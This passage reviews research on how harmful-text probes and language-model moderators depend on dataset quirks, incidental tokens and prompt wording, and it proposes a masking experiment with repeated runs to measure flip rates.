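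Fomin compared ordinary testing with testing on a whole dataset left out of training, using AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random malicious text above a random benign one. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, AUC was 0.996 in ordinary testing and 0.912 on the datasets left out. Across the four main models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset in turn and compared the weights:

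r_j = min_i (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets)

Here w_j is the weight of feature j. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe but only 0.2 when one e-mail archive is missing, r_j is 0.1, and most of the feature's apparent value came from that archive. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were unstable in this sense. A separate classifier identified a text's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

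David and Fomin (2026) point out in *Prompted to Discriminate* that the earlier analysis found these features do not causally account for the poor results on new datasets. The standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources didn't close the performance gap either. With tweets too, even if an "@" correlates with toxicity and the classifier gives it weight, the errors on another platform may have a different cause, such as insults the classifier has never seen.

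David and Fomin also tested adding text after a request and having the probe read the hidden state at the end of that text. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean changed the average AUC by −0.14, 0.07 and 1.29 points for three newer or similar-sized models. Such averages can hide large changes on individual datasets. On Llama 3.1, a sentence asking the model to read the message carefully improved results on two datasets but reduced AUC from 83 to 63 on a third. The added text also moves where the probe reads, so this is not a test of incidental tokens in the request, but it suggests that such a test should report each dataset separately.

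### Language models as moderators

A developer can also give a language model a written policy and ask it whether a post breaks the rules. This approach doesn't require training on labelled tweets, so quirks in how one dataset was collected are less of a danger. The problem can return if the developer fine-tunes the model on labelled posts, or if similar patterns occur in its other training data.

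Small changes to the instructions can matter a lot. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares an original prompt with two variations, one that swaps the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag" and one that rewords the policy. The table gives the share of harmless texts flagged, then the share of harmful texts missed.

| Model and benchmark | Original prompt | Letters exchanged | Policy reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
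| Llama 3.1, 8B, on XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Gemma 2, 9B, on Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, on WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 6% / 33% | 13% / 30% |

Swapping two letters in the question that have no bearing on the post reduced Llama's false alarms on XSTest by almost two thirds. The same change took Gemma from flagging too much to missing nearly half of the harmful texts. Qwen's results changed much less. These are small models, and the edits changed the question rather than the text being judged, so the results can't show whether a full stop in a post would have any effect. They do show that some language models respond strongly to details that shouldn't matter.

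The evidence about the posts themselves is less direct. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examined harmless comments that GPT-4o had flagged as toxic, including comments from a sample of 30,000 in the Civil Comments data. A smaller model classified roughly half of these false alarms as containing no offensive term. The paper suggests looking at meaning and context to explain why those comments were flagged. Incidental tokens could also have triggered the flags, but the comparison doesn't test them.

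*GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier for screening requests to language models and a manual review of its errors. Many false alarms seemed to come from the classifier taking individual words out of context. But the reviewers also thought that a notable portion of the supposed errors were reasonable decisions on examples with questionable benchmark labels. Masking tests on current models will have the same problem, because a prediction that changes to match the benchmark's label is not always right.

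Function words still correlate with labels in recent data. In one set of ranked answers from language models, Ravuru and Srivastava found that answers that opened with "The", "A" or "An" had 2.6 times the odds of being rejected. This correlation doesn't show that any model uses the pattern.

No one appears to have published a masking test of incidental tokens on a current moderation model. The results on planted tokens, probes and prompts make it plausible that such a model would be sensitive to these tokens to some degree, but they give no basis for estimating how sensitive.

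The original procedure would need some changes because most language models of this type learned to predict the next token from the ones before it and have no equivalent of [MASK]. The experimenter would have to delete or replace tokens instead, and could also insert handles. CheckList, a 2020 collection of behavioural tests, includes one that adds random handles and web addresses to tweets and checks whether a sentiment classifier changes its answer. The instructions and the order of the answers would have to stay fixed throughout.

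The experimenter should also submit each unedited post twice, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. If 3% of the answers changed on repetition, a flip rate of 4% after deleting the full stop would be little evidence that the model is sensitive to it. A flip rate of 12%, with random deletions still near 3%, would show that the newer model is also sensitive to the full stop.
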